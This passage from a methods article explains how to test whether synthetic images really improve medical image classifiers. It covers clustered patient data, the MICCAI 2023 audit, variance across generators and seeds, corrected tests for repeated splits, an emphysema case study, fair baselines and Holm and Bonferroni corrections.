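where ρ is the correlation between images of the same patient. For a comparison of two classifiers, what counts is the correlation in their difference, meaning how far an image that favours one arm predicts that the patient's other images will favour it too. If the 500 images come from 125 patients with four images each and ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 2.5, and the 500 images carry the information of 200. The interval for the gain then widens to −3.2 to +5.2 points. The 7,000 images that would give 80% power become about 17,700, from some 4,400 patients.

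In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) measured how often a test finds a false difference when it treats images from the same patient as independent. They were comparing a model's performance between groups of patients. Their data included 44,636 test X-rays from 11,179 patients in MIMIC-CXR, or about four per patient. They shuffled the race labels among patients to create groups with no real difference, so a sound test should give p < 0.05 about 5% of the time.

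| Measure | Tests with p < 0.05, counting images | Tests with p < 0.05, resampling patients |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 52% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 21% | 7% |
| AUROC | 13% | 6% |

The effect on a comparison of two classifiers is probably smaller. In Lotfinia and colleagues' comparison, all of a patient's images belong to one group, so a patient who is hard to diagnose counts several times against that group. When two classifiers are tested on the same images, any difficulty a patient poses for both cancels out. The remaining effect will vary between studies, so researchers have to measure it on their own data.

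The resampling tests are easy to correct for patients who have several images. A bootstrap draws patients instead of images and includes all the images of each patient drawn. A permutation test decides at random, once per patient, whether to swap the two classifiers' results on all of that patient's images. An R package on CRAN, R's public archive, adapts McNemar's test to clustered data using four methods published between 1991 and 2010.

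Clustering can also come from sources other than patients. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used Obuchowski's version of these adaptations and grouped cases in which the same pair of human readers had settled a disagreement. Genders, Spronk and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for calculating sensitivity and specificity of clustered data*, advise choosing the method to fit the clinical decision. If a doctor will act on one diagnosis per patient, researchers can combine a classifier's answers for each patient's images into one and test that.

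All of this requires knowing which images come from the same patient. Four of the ten public datasets that Lotfinia and colleagues used, including the chest X-ray collection VinDr-CXR, do not include patient identifiers.

### The audit of MICCAI 2023

The example has the median test-set size (500 images) and the median gain in accuracy (one point) that Christodoulou and colleagues found in their audit of MICCAI 2023 conference papers. They searched titles and abstracts for "classification" or "segmentation" and kept 126 papers on classifying images and 221 on outlining structures in them. Two researchers independently read each paper. Most of the papers claimed to outperform earlier methods, but few tested the claim. Test-set sizes varied widely. A quarter of the classification papers with a separate test set had fewer than 98 images in it, and a quarter had more than 4,970.

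The audit shows how much evidence usually accompanies a claim of improvement in this field. It covered new methods of all kinds, so it doesn't measure how often claims about synthetic images in particular are wrong.

The team estimated a "probability of false claims" for papers that reported no statistical test. This is the probability, given the published results, that the second-ranked method is actually at least as accurate as the first. They could calculate it for the 43 classification papers that reported a separate test set, its size, and the accuracy of at least two methods. The probability exceeded 5% in 86% of these papers and 30% in 58%.

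#### How the formula works

The calculation uses the same four cells as McNemar's test. Let p₁₀ be the true share of all such images that only the first method classifies correctly, p₀₁ the share that only the second classifies correctly, p₁₁ the share that both classify correctly, and p₀₀ the share that neither does. The first method's accuracy is p₁₁ + p₁₀ and the second's is p₁₁ + p₀₁. Since p₁₁ appears in both, the second method is at least as accurate whenever p₁₀ ≤ p₀₁.

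The method is Bayesian. It begins with a prior, a distribution that describes what is plausible before anyone sees the data, and updates it with the observed counts. The team used a flat Dirichlet prior, which treats every combination of four shares that add up to 1 as equally plausible. The update simply adds each observed count to a starting value of 1. In the example, the counts of 25, 20, 405 and 50 give

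(p₁₀, p₀₁, p₁₁, p₀₀) ~ Dirichlet(26, 21, 406, 51)

Christodoulou and colleagues drew many random sets of shares from this distribution and counted how often p₁₀ ≤ p₀₁. Comparing p₁₀ with p₀₁ requires only the first two numbers. The ratio p₁₀/(p₁₀ + p₀₁) follows a Beta(26, 21) distribution, and it is 0.5 or less exactly when p₁₀ ≤ p₀₁, which has a probability of 0.23.

On these assumptions, there is a 23% chance that the classifier trained with synthetic images is no more accurate than the one trained only on real images. This is exactly half of McNemar's two-sided mid-p value of 0.46. The two methods use the data in the same way, and a false-claim probability above 5% corresponds to a one-sided mid-p value above 0.05. The audit therefore shows that 86% of the 43 papers had too little evidence for their claims, which does not mean that those claims are false.

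The flat prior also makes improvement and deterioration equally likely and allows either to be large. A reader who expects most new methods to make little difference would use a prior concentrated near zero, which would move the probability closer to 50%.

#### The assumed agreement between models

Papers rarely report p₁₁, the proportion of images that both methods classify correctly, so the team had to assume a value. They ran five types of network on 12 medical imaging tasks and found a median p₁₁ of 0.67. They used 0.67 for every paper where it was possible, and the nearest possible value for the rest.

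Two classifiers with accuracies of 0.86 and 0.85 must both be right on at least 0.86 + 0.85 − 1 = 71% of images. The procedure would therefore set p₁₁, the share of images both get right, to 0.71, which assumes that they never make a mistake on the same image. That is implausible for two networks trained on similar data, since some images are hard for any classifier. In the example, this value would raise the number of images that only one classifier gets right from 45 to 145, and the probability of a false claim from 0.23 to 0.34.

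At low accuracies, the error goes the other way. If the accuracies were 0.60 and 0.59, the two classifiers could both be right on at most 59% of images, so the procedure would use 0.59. The better classifier would then be right wherever the other was. In a test of 500 images, it would also be right on five that the other got wrong, which gives a false-claim probability of 0.016. The assumption alone makes the same one-point gain on the same number of images look doubtful at one level of accuracy and convincing at the other.

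Christodoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with the lower and upper quartiles of their measured agreement, 0.47 and 0.83, and reached the same overall conclusion. With 0.83, the example's probability would be 0.16. Most papers probably tested on too few images to support the gains they reported, but the estimate for any single paper is rough. Authors could make the assumption unnecessary by reporting the four counts.

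#### Eight times 500, or 7,000?

The team advises using at least eight times the median number of images, which comes to 4,000 for a one-point gain, while the power calculation above gave 7,000. The two figures are based on different shares of disputed images and are answers to different questions.

The audit's criterion is the number of test images needed for an observed gain of exactly one point to bring the false-claim probability below 5%. If the true gain is one point, a study planned with only that many images has roughly a 50% chance of meeting the criterion, because about half of all such studies will observe a smaller gain. Raising that chance, called the study's power, to 80% and using a two-sided test takes nearly three times as many images.

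| Share of disputed images | Images needed by the audit's criterion | Images needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 800 | 2,400 |
| 9% | 2,400 | 7,100 |
| 15% | 4,100 | 11,800 |
| 25% | 6,800 | 19,600 |

The team's figure of 4,000 matches a disagreement of about 15%. The right-hand column is the relevant one for researchers planning a study. With 4,000 images and 9% disagreement, they would have only a 56% chance of detecting a true one-point gain.

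### Retraining

None of the four tests, nor the audit's formula, accounts for the variation from retraining the networks. Dietterich compared five tests and found that only McNemar's was acceptable for algorithms that researchers can run only once. Even a very small p-value from McNemar's test, however, applies only to the particular pair of networks they trained.

Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added this variation from retraining to the audit's formula, assuming a standard deviation of one percentage point in each method's accuracy. The difference between two methods then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points from retraining alone, so a one-point gain measured with one trained network per method remains doubtful however many test images there are.

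## Repeating the training: seeds, data splits and generators

Retraining a network changes its score because training involves random choices. A seed is a number that fixes those choices for one run, so researchers often repeat a run with several seeds and report the average score. But an experiment with synthetic images has at least four sets of random choices, and repeating it with ten seeds may vary only one of them.

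- The classifier's starting weights and the order in which it sees the images. These are the cheapest to vary. Haider and Figini (2026), in *A Controlled Benchmark of Quantum-Latent GAN Augmentation for Brain MRI*, varied nothing else across the eight seeds of their main experiment. Noriega Cedeño (2026), in *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?*, used ten classifier seeds and one fixed collection of synthetic scans.
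- The synthetic images drawn from the generator. A trained generator can produce a different set every time. Kua and Song gave each of their three runs a new subsample, but always from the same stored pool.
- The generator's own training. Two GANs trained on the same scans from different starting weights will not produce quite the same images. *Generative Augmentation for EEG Motor Imagery Classification* (2026), which concerns brain-wave recordings instead of images, describes an unusually thorough design: three trainings of the generator, four synthetic datasets from each, and new classifiers for every dataset. It found no significant gain.
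- The split of patients into training and test sets. A new split changes what the generator and the classifier learn, and also which patients test them. Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Synthetic data augmentation for CT-based emphysema subtype classification*, drew a new split and retrained their generators for each of ten seeds.

| Study | Classifier runs per condition | Synthetic images | Generator training | Train-test split |
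|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kua and Song | 3 | new subsample of one pool | once | fixed |
| Haider and Figini | 8 | fixed | once | fixed |
| Noriega Cedeño | 10 | fixed | once | fixed |
| *Generative Augmentation for EEG Motor Imagery Classification* | 12 | four sets per generator | 3 times | new for each generator |
| Dietrich and McShannon | 10 | new for each run | 10 times | new for each run |

The choices that are easiest to vary matter less than some others. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier and colleagues changed one source of randomness at a time, 200 times each, on five tasks that included image classification and image segmentation. Resampling the data caused the most variation. The starting weights usually caused less than half as much variance, about the same as the order of the data. Repeating the search for good training settings, such as the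 learning rate, added roughly as much as the starting weights. None of the five tasks involved a generator, so the experiments don't show where a generator would rank among these sources of variation.

Training results can vary even when every seed is fixed. *Uncertain but Useful* (2025) reports that tiny rounding errors during training can lead FastSurfer, a network that outlines brain regions, to different solutions on identical data. Changing the seed produced a similar pattern of variation.

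### The variance of an average gain

Suppose researchers train G generators on the same real images. For each generator they train S pairs of classifiers, one with synthetic images and one without, and they score every classifier on the same test set. The average gain then has a variance of roughly

variance = σ²(cases) + σ²(generator)/G + σ²(classifier)/(G × S)

Here σ(cases) is the standard error due to the choice of test images, σ(generator) is the standard deviation of the gain across trained generators, and σ(classifier) is the standard deviation of the gain across pairs of classifiers that share a generator.

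Take again the invented test set of 500 images, with a gain of 1 percentage point and a standard error of 1.34 points from the test images. Suppose that σ(generator) is 0.8 points and σ(classifier) is 1.0. A team trains one generator and ten pairs of classifiers. Looking only at the spread of the ten gains, it calculates a standard error of 1.0/√10 = 0.32 and a t-value of 1/0.32, or about 3.2, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. The paper reports a significant improvement. The full standard error, however, is

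√(1.34² + 0.8² + 1.0²/10) = 1.59

and the 95% interval for the gain runs from −2.1 to +4.1 points.

| Generators × classifier pairs for each | Standard error from training alone | With 500 test images | With 7,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 1.28 | 1.85 | 1.33 |
| 1 × 10 | 0.86 | 1.59 | 0.93 |
| 1 × 100 | 0.81 | 1.56 | 0.88 |
| 5 × 2 | 0.48 | 1.42 | 0.60 |
| 10 × 1 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.54 |

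Training ninety more pairs of classifiers on the same generator barely reduces the standard error from training. Using five generators with two pairs each takes as many classifier runs as one generator with ten pairs, but cuts that standard error nearly in half. The improvement is hard to see with only 500 test images, because the test images contribute most of the uncertainty. With 7,000 test images, the number that gives 80% power for a fixed pair of networks, the use of a single generator becomes the main source of uncertainty. Even with ten generators, the standard error is then more than half the size of the gain.

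The formula somewhat overstates the uncertainty from the test images. Part of the 1.34 comes from images on which one pair of networks happens to disagree but another pair would not, and that part shrinks when researchers average over runs. The formula also understates uncertainty in another way, because it has no term for the choice of training patients, who are the same in every run.

Bouthillier and colleagues give a more general version. If k runs share some fixed choice, their scores are correlated, and the variance of their average is

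V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρV

where V is the variance of one run's score and ρ is the average correlation between runs. More runs shrink V/k towards zero but leave ρV in place. When the team varied only the starting weights, even the most favourable of the five tasks never gave an average more precise than two fully independent runs would have given. Varying everything except the training settings was worth between two and 100 independent runs, depending on the task. It took 21 hours for 100 runs, against 1,070 hours when each run also repeated the search for settings.

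Drawing more images from one generator is no substitute for training another. Räisä and Honkela (2024), in *A Bias-Variance Decomposition for Ensembles over Multiple Synthetic Datasets*, studied predictors trained on synthetic data alone. They averaged the predictions from m datasets, each from its own generator, and derived the expected squared error:

error = (model variance + synthetic-data variance)/m + real-data variance + bias² + noise

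Synthetic-data variance is the variation between trained generators. A larger dataset from a single generator can reduce model variance but not synthetic-data variance. Neither a larger dataset nor more generators can reduce real-data variance, because every generator learned from the same real data. Two datasets give half of the possible benefit and ten give 90%. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) likewise recommends training several generators, on the grounds that treating one generator's output as real data ignores the errors made in generating it.

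#### Two brain MRI studies

The invented example closely resembles a real result. Noriega Cedeño trained twelve GANs, one for each combination of four diagnostic classes and three viewing planes, and used their images to train three types of classifier. For MobileViTV2, a small pretrained network, adding one filtered synthetic image per real image raised accuracy by 1.02 points over ten seeds. The 95% interval was 0.54 to 1.54 points, and the p-value was 0.0104 after correction for multiple comparisons. A random forest did not benefit, and a network trained from scratch had gains that were not significant after correction.

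The twelve GANs count as one generator in the formula, because each produced a different kind of image and Noriega Cedeño trained each of them once. The narrow interval therefore reflects only the variation from retraining the classifier on the same synthetic images and testing it on the same 1,000 scans. 1.02 points is about ten of those scans. If the two arms classified 5% of the scans differently, the choice of test scans alone would add a standard error of about 0.7 points, enough to extend the interval below zero. Retraining the GANs could widen it further.

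Haider and Figini measured how retraining a generator affects the classifier's accuracy. Their study compared a small GAN with a version in which a simulated quantum circuit replaced part of the generator. With 5% of the real training images, the classifier's accuracy was 0.783 without synthetic images, 0.798 with images from the ordinary GAN and 0.795 with images from the quantum one. In a separate check, they trained the generators with three different seeds while keeping the classifier's seed fixed. Accuracy varied by up to 0.023, more than either gain. With 10% of the real images, it varied by up to 0.010.

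They describe this variation as similar to or smaller than the variation between classifier seeds. That is true of single runs, but averaging over eight classifier seeds reduces the variation from the classifier but not from the generator. Their main finding, that no kind of synthetic image gave a significant gain, still holds, because additional uncertainty can only make a difference less significant. The same uncertainty weakens their conclusion that the two generators perform equally well.

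#### How to divide a fixed budget

Retraining generators is expensive. Noriega Cedeño's twelve GANs took about 162 hours on a graphics processor, so five complete sets would take about 810. If training a generator costs c times as much as training a pair of classifiers, a standard result from survey sampling gives the most efficient number of pairs per generator:

S = √c × σ(classifier)/σ(generator)

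With the values in the example and c = 10, S is about 4, so a team should train four pairs of classifiers for each generator and use the rest of its budget to train more generators. If training a generator takes as much compute as training a classifier, one pair per generator is about right.

### Tests on repeated runs

A run-level test treats the repeated runs, not the test images, as the random sample. The usual choice is the paired t-test. Each run trains both arms with the same split and the same seed, and the difference between their scores is one gain. For k gains with mean ḡ and standard deviation s,

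t = ḡ / (s/√k)

which researchers compare with a t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The test assumes that the gains are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution. If five runs give gains of 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.0 points, the mean is 1.0, t is 3.4 and the p-value is 0.03.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test doesn't assume that the gains are normally distributed. It ranks the gains by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the negative ones. Like the permutation test, it treats each gain as equally likely to be positive or negative under the null hypothesis. The p-value is the share of all possible sign patterns that would give a result at least as lopsided as the observed one.

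Five gains have 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of signs. The two most extreme are all positive and all negative, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625. The Wilcoxon test gives exactly this value for the five gains above, which are all positive. With five paired runs, this test cannot reach the 0.05 level, however large the improvement. Five runs are common; *Generative Modeling of Complex-Valued Brain MRI Data* (2026), for instance, describes training each configuration five times. The smallest possible p-value falls to 0.031 with six runs and 0.002 with ten.

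Neither test takes account of what the seeds left fixed. Ten runs on one generator support a conclusion about that generator, no matter how small the p-value. To generalise to new generators, researchers can average the gains within each generator and apply the test to those averages. In the example with a one-point gain, the three designs with ten pairs of classifiers would typically give these results:

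| Design | What the test treats as the sample | t | Degrees of freedom | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 generator × 10 pairs | 10 classifier pairs | 3.2 | 9 | 0.01 |
| 5 generators × 2 pairs | 5 generator averages | 2.1 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 10 generators × 1 pair | 10 generators | 2.5 | 9 | 0.04 |

The design with one generator has the smallest p-value because its test leaves out the variation between generators. None of the three designs accounts for the uncertainty from the test images.

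#### Hierarchical models and bootstraps

A hierarchical model estimates the sources of variation together. For run s on generator g, it can be written as

gain(g, s) = μ + u(g) + e(g, s)

where μ is the average gain over all generators, u(g) is how far generator g departs from it, and e(g, s) is what remains from the classifiers' training. Fitting the model gives an estimate of μ, with a standard error that includes both sources. It also handles unequal numbers of runs per generator. With the same number for each, it gives essentially the same answer as a t-test on the generators' averages.

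Researchers can add a term for each test patient to the statistical model. Dietterich describes an early example from DELVE, a project for evaluating learning methods. Its team divided a large dataset into one test set and several training sets with no cases in common, then ran an analysis of variance with terms for the algorithm, the training set and each test case. Few medical datasets are large enough to divide that way. The number of generators also limits the analysis, because a standard deviation estimated from three generators can easily be off by half.

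A bootstrap can follow the same structure. In each round, the program draws generators, then training runs within each generator, then test patients, all with replacement, and recalculates the average gain. If there is only one generator, every round draws the same one, so the interval cannot include variation between generators.

Bouthillier and colleagues suggest bootstrapping a confidence interval for the probability that one method beats another in a single paired run. They call a method better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75. In their simulations with 50 runs per method, this rule gave about 5% false positives and missed about 30% of meaningful improvements. Comparing single runs gave about 10% false positives and missed about 75%. In the running example, if the true average gain is 1 point, the synthetic arm would score higher about 78%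 of the time when a new generator and a new pair of classifiers are trained. A hospital that plans to train only once may find this probability more useful than an average.

### Random splits of the same patients

Many teams repeat their experiment on several random splits of one dataset and apply a paired t-test to the results. The gains are not independent, because the splits reuse the same patients. When each split puts 70% of patients in the training set, any two training sets share about 70% of their patients, and any two test sets share about 30%.

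Dietterich simulated this procedure with two algorithms that were equally accurate overall but made their errors on different kinds of cases. By chance, a small dataset will contain too many cases that suit one of them. That algorithm then tends to win on split after split, and the t-test counts each win as new evidence. The more splits Dietterich used, the more often the test falsely showed a difference. He concluded that researchers should never use the procedure.

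Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, worked out a correction. Let ρ be the correlation between the gains from two splits, and s² the observed variance of the gains over J splits. Correlated gains lie closer together than independent ones, so s² is too small, and averaging them removes less of the error. Together these two effects give

variance of the average gain = (1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)) × s²

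The usual t-test has only the 1/J. The difficulty is that ρ is unknown, and Nadeau and Bengio proved that no general method can estimate the variance without bias from the results of the splits. They therefore made an approximation. If a classifier's result on a case depended only on the case, and not on the training set, ρ would equal the share of the data used for testing. The corrected standard error is then

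s × √(1/J + n(test)/n(train))

For ten 70/30 splits, the corrected standard error is s × √(0.1 + 0.43) = 0.73s, which is 2.3 times the 0.32s from the usual formula. This correction reduces a t-value of 3.2 to 1.4 and raises its p-value from 0.01 to 0.20. With 100 splits, the corrected standard error is 6.6 times the usual one, because the usual one keeps shrinking as splits are added while the corrected one almost stops.

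Nadeau and Bengio checked the correction on a letter-recognition task, using 500 datasets of 300 examples each and tests that should have given 10% false positives. The ordinary t-test gave far more, while the corrected test was usually close to 10% or slightly below it. Using more than 15 splits added little power. They expected the approximation to hold for classifiers that change little from one training set to another, and to be less reliable for unstable ones such as decision trees. A large network trained on a hundred images may well be unstable, so the correction could be too large or too small, but it is still much better than none. The R package correctR (*Corrected test statistics for comparing machine learning models on correlated samples*) implements the correction, along with versions for cross-validation.

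Dietterich's alternative is the 5×2cv test. Researchers split the data in half at random, train both arms on each half and test them on the other, and do this for five splits in total. The test divides the first gain from the first split by a standard deviation pooled over all five splits. Alpaydin (1999), in *Combined 5 X 2 Cv F Test*, noticed that the result could depend on things that should not matter, such as which gain comes first. A version that combines all ten gains gave fewer false positives and had more power.

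Both versions train on only half of the data. Theory predicts larger gains from synthetic images when real images are few, so a gain measured with half of the patients may overstate the gain with all of them.

### The emphysema study

In their August 2026 study, Dietrich and McShannon changed more between training runs than most researchers in this field do. They trained ResNet18, a standard network pretrained on everyday photographs, to classify lung tissue as normal or as one of two types of emphysema, a disease that destroys the walls of the air sacs. They used a public collection of 168 small square patches cut from the CT scans of 39 people: 59 patches of normal tissue, 50 of centrilobular emphysema and 59 of paraseptal emphysema.

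For each of ten seeds, the researchers put 70% of the people in the training set and 30% in the test set, which gave between 43 and 60 test patches. They trained three generators on the training patches alone. Two were variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code, alter the code slightly and rebuild an image from it. The third was a GAN. Classical augmentation, with flips and quarter turns, was the fourth source of images. They added 0.5, 1 or 2 images per real patch from each source, which made 12 conditions. The real-only baseline and a majority vote of the four classifiers trained with one added image per real patch brought the total to 14.

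The main measure was balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 0.333. The average over ten seeds was 0.522 for real patches only and 0.541 for the majority vote. The other averages were:

| Source of added images | Half per real patch | One per real patch | Two per real patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.516 | 0.513 | 0.509 |
| Variational autoencoder, looser settings | 0.524 | 0.503 | 0.508 |
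| GAN | 0.525 | 0.548 | 0.494 |
| Classical augmentation | 0.528 | 0.520 | 0.523 |

Six of the nine conditions with generated images scored below the baseline. The best, the GAN at a one-to-one ratio, gained 0.026, with an uncorrected Wilcoxon p-value of 0.084. The majority vote gained 0.019 (p = 0.275). A Friedman test for any difference among the 14 conditions gave p = 0.60.

The same GAN condition raised sensitivity for centrilobular emphysema, the hardest class, from 0.257 to 0.385 (p = 0.074), but the first autoencoder at a one-to-one ratio lowered AUROC from 0.676 to 0.639 (uncorrected p = 0.027). None of these differences was significant after correction.

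#### What the study could have detected

Dietrich and McShannon report effect sizes as Cohen's d, here the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the ten gains. For the best condition d was 0.47, so the standard deviation was about 0.055. Pairing the two arms by split reduced the standard deviation, which would have been about 0.095 with unrelated splits. They calculated that ten seeds gave 80% power to detect a d of 0.89, or a gain of about 0.05.

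That calculation uses a significance level of 0.05, but the researchers made 13 comparisons with the baseline, so they required a p-value below 0.05/13 = 0.00385. Ten paired runs have 1,024 possible patterns of signs. If all ten favour the same arm, the Wilcoxon p-value is 2/1,024 = 0.00195, which passes. If nine favour one arm and only the smallest difference goes the other way, it is 4/1,024 = 0.00391, which fails. A condition could therefore pass only if all ten seeds favoured the same arm.

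If the gains follow a normal distribution, d must be about 2.0, a gain of about 0.11 in balanced accuracy, for an 80% chance that all ten gains are positive. If the true d were 0.47, as observed for the GAN, that chance would be about 2%. The study was therefore almost certain to miss an improvement of that size, or a similar amount of harm.

The abstract's wording, "no benefit was detected", is correct, but it does not mean that there was no benefit. An ordinary t-interval for the GAN's gain runs from −0.014 to +0.066. Nadeau and Bengio's correction for overlapping splits widens it to −0.065 to +0.117, which includes both serious harm and a large improvement. The researchers also note that they did not tune the generators or try diffusion models.

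More seeds would not have settled the question. By the same correction, even an unlimited number of random splits would leave a standard error of about 0.036, larger than the best gain in the study. A clearer answer would require scans from more than 39 people.

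## Experiments with many conditions: fair controls and multiple comparisons

The emphysema study compared 13 training conditions with one real-only baseline. This design is common because nobody knows in advance which generator or synthetic-to-real ratio will work. It can lead to two errors, however many test images and seeds the team uses. The synthetic conditions may differ from the baseline in something besides the synthetic images, and the best of many results tends to look good even when none of the conditions helps.

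### What the real-only arm needs

Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2021), in *GAN-Based Data Augmentation and Anonymization for Skin-Lesion Analysis*, reviewed 18 papers that used GAN images to train medical networks. Some teams chose settings for the synthetic arm by looking at the test set. Some tuned that arm more thoroughly than the baseline, trained the baseline with outdated methods, or ran each arm only once.

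A fair real-only arm gets everything the synthetic arm gets except the synthetic images. *nnU-Net Revisited* (2024), a critique of research on 3D scans, makes a similar recommendation, because researchers often give a new method training data, pretraining or hardware that its baselines lack.

| What both arms should get | Rival explanation that this removes |
|---|---|
| The same search for training settings | The synthetic arm had better settings |
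| The same number of optimiser steps | The synthetic arm trained for longer |
| The same classical augmentation | Flipping and rotating real images would have worked as well |
| The same weight on each class | The synthetic images only made the classifier diagnose a rare disease more often |

#### Tuning

Settings such as the learning rate matter a great deal when real images are scarce, which is also when researchers turn to synthetic ones. In *Tune It or Don't Use It*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021) trained a standard network on 1% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. It reached about 46% accuracy with typical default settings and about 58% with the best settings. They then tuned an ordinary network and eight methods designed for small datasets on six image collections, including one of skin lesions. The ordinary network beat seven of the eight methods.

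A team that tunes its synthetic arm for weeks but leaves the baseline on default settings could report a large gain even if the synthetic images are useless. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which the researchers' own GAN improved AUROC and three alternative generators did not. Their GAN may have been better, or they may have tuned it more carefully.

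#### Optimiser steps

An optimiser step is one update of the network's weights, based on a small batch of images, and an epoch is one pass through the whole training set. If both arms train for 30 epochs, an arm with ten synthetic images for each real one takes 11 times as many steps as the arm with only the real images.

Sagers, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting medical image classifiers with synthetic data from latent diffusion models*, used this ratio to train classifiers for nine skin diseases. They trained every arm for up to 30 epochs and stopped a run when validation accuracy had not improved for three epochs. With 32 real images per disease, the synthetic images raised accuracy by up to 13.2 points. With 228 per disease, the three ways of generating images changed accuracy by +2.0, −0.4 and −2.2 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

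This fits the theory that synthetic images help most when real ones are scarce. It could also mean that the baseline trained for too few steps, since a small training set gives few steps per epoch. Even with 64 real images per disease, the real-only classifier was right 26.3% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. A real-only arm trained on the same real images for as many steps as the synthetic arm would separate the two explanations.

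#### Classical augmentation

Sagers and colleagues tested synthetic images with and without classical augmentation, and they helped in both cases when real images were few. Bissoto and colleagues flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the real images in every arm of their experiment, which had 14,805 real training images, four kinds of GAN and ten runs per condition. Adding GAN images clearly improved performance on only one of five test sets. In their preliminary work, gains had been erratic, and neither the choice of GAN nor any other factor explained them.

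*Does DCGAN-Based Synthetic Augmentation Improve Brain Tumor MRI Classification?* (Khan and bin Aslam, 2026) also used the same settings and classical augmentation in both arms. One classifier was trained on 5,600 real brain scans and the other on the same scans plus 2,000 GAN images. Both classified 96% of 1,600 real test scans correctly. The second classifier mistook fewer gliomas for meningiomas (31 instead of 39) but more for healthy brains (28 instead of 18). Both runs stopped at epoch 20, so the synthetic arm took about a third more training steps without improving the reported accuracy. The evidence is thin because each arm had only one run, there was no significance test, and rounding to whole percentages could hide a difference of nearly a point.

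#### Class balance

Adding synthetic images of a rare disease also changes the class balance. Researchers can match this in the real-only arm by using class weights or by showing the network the real rare cases more often (oversampling).

*Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026) compares training with and without class weights on photographs of faces. Synthetic images added 1.02 ± 1.72 points without weights and 1.02 ± 1.49 with them. Class balance therefore doesn't explain the gain, but the gain is smaller than its spread in both cases.

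Discarding common cases to balance the classes is a poorer control. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) scored classifiers by the Matthews correlation between predictions and true labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A classifier trained on all 58,499 real image slices scored 0.784, and one trained on a class-balanced subset scored 0.728. Adding 40,000 synthetic slices to the full real set raised the score to 0.852. The balanced subset's low score could come from having fewer real images, whereas class weights would have kept them all. When the real set had only 500 slices, adding the same 40,000 synthetic ones lowered the score. In theory, the generator's errors should dominate at that ratio of 80 synthetic slices per real one.

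In *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) picked out everyday photographs that a network was slow to learn. Adding synthetic variants of these images improved accuracy more than repeating the originals did, and repeating the originals more than once did harm. They argue that repetition also amplifies the chance details of each picture.

If the generator was pretrained on outside images, the experiment needs another control arm, in which the classifier is trained on relevant real images from that outside collection. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) recommends this comparison for future research.

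### How useless conditions produce a gain

Suppose a team tries four synthetic conditions and none has any effect, so each measured gain is just random error. If the four errors are independent, the chance that all of them fall below zero is 1 in 16, so at least one condition will beat the baseline 15 times out of 16. The largest of the four gains will be, on average, 1.03 standard errors above zero. With the invented test set of 500 images, where the standard error was 1.34 points, that is 1.4 points, which is more than the median improvement of one point in the MICCAI audit.

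| Useless conditions tried | Average best gain, in standard errors | Average best gain with 500 test images | Chance that at least one gain is "significant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.4 points | 10% |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.9 points | 18% |
| 12 | 1.63 | 2.2 points | 26% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.5 points | 40% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.0 points | 72% |

The last column counts only gains, not losses, with a two-sided p-value below 0.05. A study can easily reach 50 comparisons, since three generators, four ratios and four classifiers already make 48. Each extra measure, such as F1 or the sensitivity for one disease, adds another 48.

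In a real experiment the gains are correlated, because every condition shares the same baseline and test images. If the correlation is 0.5, the best of four useless conditions shows an average gain of 0.73 standard errors, instead of the 1.03 expected if the gains were independent. But if the shared baseline happens to score low, all four gains rise together, so four positive results don't count as four independent confirmations.

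*Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* mentions a 2018 study that tried eight mixtures of real and synthetic images. Only one improved AUROC over the real-only baseline, and several lowered it. The 2021 review by Bissoto and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the 2018 study, lists this result in a table as a gain of one point. Christodoulou and colleagues name this kind of selection, in which researchers test many models on one test set and report the best, as a major cause of false claims in medical imaging.

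### Correcting the p-values

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections both keep the chance of any false positive across all the comparisons at or below 5%, regardless of how the results are correlated.

Bonferroni multiplies every p-value by the number of comparisons. Holm first sorts the p-values. With four comparisons, it multiplies the smallest by 4, the next by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1. If a corrected value comes out lower than the one before it, it is raised to match. Here are both methods applied to four invented p-values:

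| Original p-value | Bonferroni | Holm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 0.015 | 0.060 | 0.045 |
| 0.030 | 0.120 | 0.060 |
| 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.200 |

Three of the original values are below 0.05. One remains significant after Bonferroni and two after Holm.

Holm's smaller multipliers still keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Suppose three of the four conditions are useless. Before Holm wrongly accepts the first of these, it can have accepted only the one condition that works, so at least three comparisons remain and the multiplier is at least 3. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the three useless conditions to have an original p-value below 0.05/3, and the chance of that is at most 3 × 0.05/3, or 5%. The same reasoning works for any number of useless conditions. Holm never finds fewer significant results than Bonferroni, so it is the better choice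 for p-values.

Sagers and colleagues used a more lenient method, Benjamini–Hochberg, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Three of the four p-values in the table would count as significant under it. The method is reasonable for choosing which conditions to study further, but less so for a final claim.

None of these methods corrects the size of the measured gain. If the best of four conditions passes Holm's test, its measured gain is still likely to be too large.

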